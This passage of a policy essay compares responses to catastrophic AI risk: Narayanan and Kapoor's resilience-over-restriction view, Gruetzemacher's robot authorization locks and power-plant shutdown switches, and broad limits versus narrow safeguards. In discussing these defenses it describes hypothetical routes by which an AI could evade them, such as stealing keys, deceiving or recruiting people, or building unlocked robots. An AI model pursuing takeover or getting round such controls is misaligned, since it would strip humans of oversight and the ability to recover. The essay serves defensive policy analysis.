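The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that such restrictions are necessary. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that people will adopt AI gradually, as they did electricity and the internet. They recommend resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand harm and adapt to it, as the main defense against catastrophe. They also warn that drastic measures against a superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology.

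Their follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, appeared in 2026 and explains what they mean by drastic. An intervention is more extraordinary, and needs a stronger justification, if it

- acts on harm that officials expect but haven't seen
- restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm
- bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency order

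Most restrictions on industry would meet at least the first two conditions. For example, a limit on advanced magnets would burden carmakers because of what an AI might one day do with motors.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main practical objection to controls is that they depend on a single chokepoint and fail all at once when somebody gets around it. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons took an international inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and it worked as well as it did because bombs need enriched uranium. They see no equivalent obstacle for AI, because the methods are widely known and competitors match the leading models within months. They consider chip export controls a modest, normal measure, but not an effective way to keep dangerous abilities from spreading.

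Encryption is the best historical example for critics of broad restrictions. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software, sought a way to read private messages, and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. It later dropped most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Broad limits would have delayed those benefits, which officials at the time could hardly have listed in advance.

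The alternative to restriction has already been tried against computer attacks. Governments didn't ration computers when worms began to spread across the internet and teenagers could knock major shopping sites offline. Instead, software companies paid people to report flaws, tested their programs automatically and learned to distribute repairs quickly. Free tools that find flaws far faster than any unaided person helped defenders more than attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan would extend this kind of help to schools, hospitals and power grids. They also want better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials to protect against biological attacks.

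A finished model is hard to contain, since it fits on a disk and runs on a few chips. But frontier training still depends on thousands of chips made with ASML's machines, so the claim that AI has no physical bottleneck is less convincing. This dependence gives governments some control over who trains the next dangerous model first, though little over who copies it.

Their essays are also mainly about people misusing AI. Cybersecurity improved because companies survived the early worms and could learn from them. People would get no second attempt after an irreversible loss of control, so resilience has to include measures that keep recovery possible.

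Governments have invested less in resilience than its value for money seems to justify, and Kapoor and Narayanan blame the amount of coordination it takes. Legislators have to provide money, agencies have to share information, and thousands of hospitals and utilities have to do the work. A president can restrict a company with one order. Restrictions also feel fairer to many voters because they fall on the companies that create the risk.

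### Locks, switches and monitored equipment

Gruetzemacher proposes resilience measures for the irreversible cases. He aims to move recovery from "impossible" to "extremely costly". Defenders can't expect to outsmart a superintelligence, so he wants them to rely on physical and mathematical facts that no intelligence can change.

Gruetzemacher's measure for robots is hardware authorization. Each robot would regularly need a cryptographic message from a system that people control, and would stop without it. The robot's hardware or firmware would do the check, so other software couldn't override it. If the code were well designed, even a very intelligent AI couldn't forge the message, because finding the secret key would take more computation than exists. The AI would have to steal the key or persuade someone to use it. Gruetzemacher counts that as progress, since an attempt to deceive people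 might fail and may expose the AI.

For electricity, he proposes a physical shutdown at every large power plant and distribution system, which people on site could operate and no hacker could disable. Restarting would take two people, each with physical proof of identity, so that an AI couldn't turn the power back on by itself or with a single recruit.

The robot lock might be very cheap. If it added $100 to the price of each of a million robots, it would cost $100 million in total, and it would break even if it lowered the probability of a $100 trillion loss by 0.0001 percentage points. This estimate leaves out the cost of running the authorization system and the cost of robots stopping when they shouldn't. A hospital, for example, would need a backup plan in case its connection failed.

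Both measures have gaps. The lock protects robots from hijacking, but an AI that controlled a robot factory could build robots without the lock, so governments would have to require it well before factories can run without people. The power switch would not affect small private generators or solar panels on satellites, and using it would cause the blackout that Gruetzemacher fears could harm billions. He therefore also wants governments to prepare supplies of food, medicine and backup power. Leaders would be more willing to order a shutdown if they expected people to survive it, and that willingness could help deter an AI from attempting a takeover.

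Technical locks do little against an AI that works by manipulating people, so Gruetzemacher would also regulate dual-use technologies by monitoring the equipment used to make biological agents and, if it is ever built, the equipment used to make atomically precise products. This would make it harder for someone an AI had deceived or hired to get the means to do mass harm.

He considers such regulation useful but "more politically challenging" than security engineering. He says little about why, beyond noting that American proposals on biological risks have advanced without clear political support. The likely reason is that monitoring laboratory equipment imposes paperwork, delay and some loss of privacy on thousands of researchers who have done nothing wrong, for a benefit that none of them will notice. By contrast, a power company that installs a better switch also protects itself from ordinary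 hackers, and its customers lose nothing. Monitoring also requires a legal definition of dangerous equipment, which manufacturers will dispute.

Monitoring for atomic-scale production might be easier to start now, when there is no industry to object, but nobody knows what the equipment would look like. In biology, checks may face less political opposition than Gruetzemacher suggests, since Kapoor and Narayanan, who oppose most restrictions, want some of the same ones.

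He acknowledges that many of his measures would have little effect unless most of the world adopted them. He says his two technical measures are examples, and that experts would have to draw up a complete list of what keeps recovery possible. He isn't sure that any organization could manage the task.

### Broad limits and narrow safeguards

A broad limit restricts how much an industry may produce or build. A narrow safeguard leaves the quantity alone and changes the product.

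| | Broad limit on an industry | Narrow safeguard on its products |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A ban on new data centers, or a cap on robot production | A lock in each robot, or a manual switch at each power plant |
| Forgone benefits | Large, and mostly invisible to officials | Small, unless the safeguard often stops equipment by mistake |
| Leakage | Production moves elsewhere | Buyers import unprotected products, or an AI builds its own |
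| Reversibility | Legislators can repeal it, but lost suppliers and customers may not return | Owners can stop using it, but can rarely add it to products already sold |
| International agreement | Necessary from the start for most industries | Unnecessary for local protection, necessary against an AI operating abroad |

New York adopted a broad limit in July 2026, when it imposed a one-year ban on building data centers that use 50 megawatts or more (Ars Technica's *New York bans data center construction for a year, rattling AI industry* (2026)). The ban would do very little to defend against an uncontrolled AI, because a developer can build in another state or design a 49-megawatt site, and an AI doesn't have to run in New York. It would be unfair to judge the ban on that basis, however, since the public concerns behind such bans are pollution, energy prices and water.

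Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium in December 2025, partly to slow AI research. Buterin answered that governments should instead prepare the means to cut computing power by 90 to 99 percent if the danger became acute, according to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*. His pause button would put a narrow safeguard on each machine and keep an extremely broad limit in reserve. Few benefits would be lost until it was used, but it needs more international agreement than anything else in this debate, because if one large country left its chips unlocked, they could keep running through the pause.

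Narrow safeguards cost far less than a broad limit on building robots, and a country can start with them without waiting for its rivals. But they work only if engineers have thought of the right attack. If millions of robots had the same lock, an AI that found one flaw in it could get into all of them. A broad limit protects even against flaws that no one has discovered, because it leaves fewer robots to take over. A government that believed the risk was high and that its engineers were likely to overlook something could reasonably accept the cost of a broad limit as well, provided the other main producers joined.

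Safeguards on individual products also don't address Critch's scenario, in which companies lawfully automate until people depend on machines they no longer direct. Robots could have working locks and power plants working switches, but nobody would dare use them because the food supply would stop. A rule that kept enough trained people in farming, transport and electricity to run them by hand would reduce that danger. It would also keep food and power prices higher, whether or not an AI ever got out of control.
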